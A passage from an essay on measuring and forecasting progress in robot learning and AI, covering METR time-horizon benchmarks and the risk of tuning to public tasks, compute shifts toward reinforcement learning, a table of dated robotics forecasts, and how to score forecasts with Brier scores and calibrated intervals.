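The most useful check is to rerun old systems under the new conditions. If a 2024 policy does as well as a 2026 policy when both have the same camera, demonstrations and tuning time, robots have not become better at learning. This requires laboratories to keep old policies, code and hardware working, which few have a reason to do.

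A developer can tune a model to a test by accident. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached, and the topics of these tasks were public. A company could raise its result just by training on similar problems. When METR asked about the high scores of Opus 4.6 on some public tasks, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because the model also does well on similar tasks.

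Larger budgets cause bursts that can last for years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold afterwards because companies moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its compute this way can increase that share tenfold only twice before reaching 100%. After that, this kind of training can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

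Several causes can act at once, and a burst can lead to lasting progress. Moving simulation to graphics cards produced a one-off gain in speed, but it let researchers try many more ideas in a day. If those ideas improve the algorithms, the growth rate may stay higher after the jump. Only measurements from the following years can show whether it does.

### Scoring dated forecasts

A forecast that a burst will end is useful because it can turn out wrong. The prediction of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 includes a period and a cause, but it also needs a working test and a threshold, such as a doubling time of more than six months over a full year. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a slowdown in its results could mean only that the test has too few difficult tasks.

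*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how quickly a forecaster can learn from a dated prediction. When its author made forecasts for 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the earlier trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the author already considered the software engineering forecasts much too conservative. A forecaster of robot skills could review predictions in the same way.

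Robot forecasts are rarely precise enough for that. The table lists several forecasts with their dates and results.

| Forecast | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998): home computers match the brain's processing power | Before 2030 | Roughly met in 2022 for parallel arithmetic, but with far too little memory |
| Moravec (1998): machines match people at movement and hand-eye coordination | About 2048 | Open |
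| Pratt (2015): robotics diversifies explosively | None | Impossible to score |
| Brooks (2018): dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| Dorner (2021): the trend in learning Walker Walk breaks down | Soon | Correct, though the date is vague |
| Roth (2026): Tesla's FSD drives about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement | 2030 to 2033 | Open |

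Brooks has kept the most systematic record among these forecasters. In January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he reviews it every January. Many of his dates have the form "no earlier than". Such a forecast fails only if the event happens early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. A sceptic can therefore make many correct forecasts without showing any ability to predict when progress will come. The prediction about hands is a better test because it also has a latest date.

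Probabilities make it possible to compare optimists and sceptics fairly. The Brier score for a forecast is

(p − x)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 a robot will assemble an unfamiliar IKEA dressing table in at most four times the time a person needs. The score is 0.04 if a robot does so and 0.64 if none does. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is worse than that would have done better to express no opinion.

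A forecaster predicting a quantity can give a 90% interval and count how often the result falls inside it, which should be about nine times in ten. But with only ten forecasts, a forecaster whose intervals are exactly right will still have three or more misses about 7% of the time. Forecasts that depend on the same trend also tend to fail together. If robot data stop growing, predictions about laundry, cooking and warehouse work could all be wrong for that one reason, and should not be counted as three separate mistakes.

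A forecaster should write down the date, the exact task, the required success rate, the permitted human help and the source that will decide the result. There should also be a rule for what to do if the test changes or becomes too easy. The forecaster should record the reason for the forecast, such as an expected doubling of robot data every year, because a prediction can come true for a different reason. Revisions should be new entries, with the old ones left in place.

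Each forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as the assumption that the last five years' growth rate will continue, or that nothing will change. If the forecaster scores no better than the baseline over several years, the extra reasoning has not improved the predictions.
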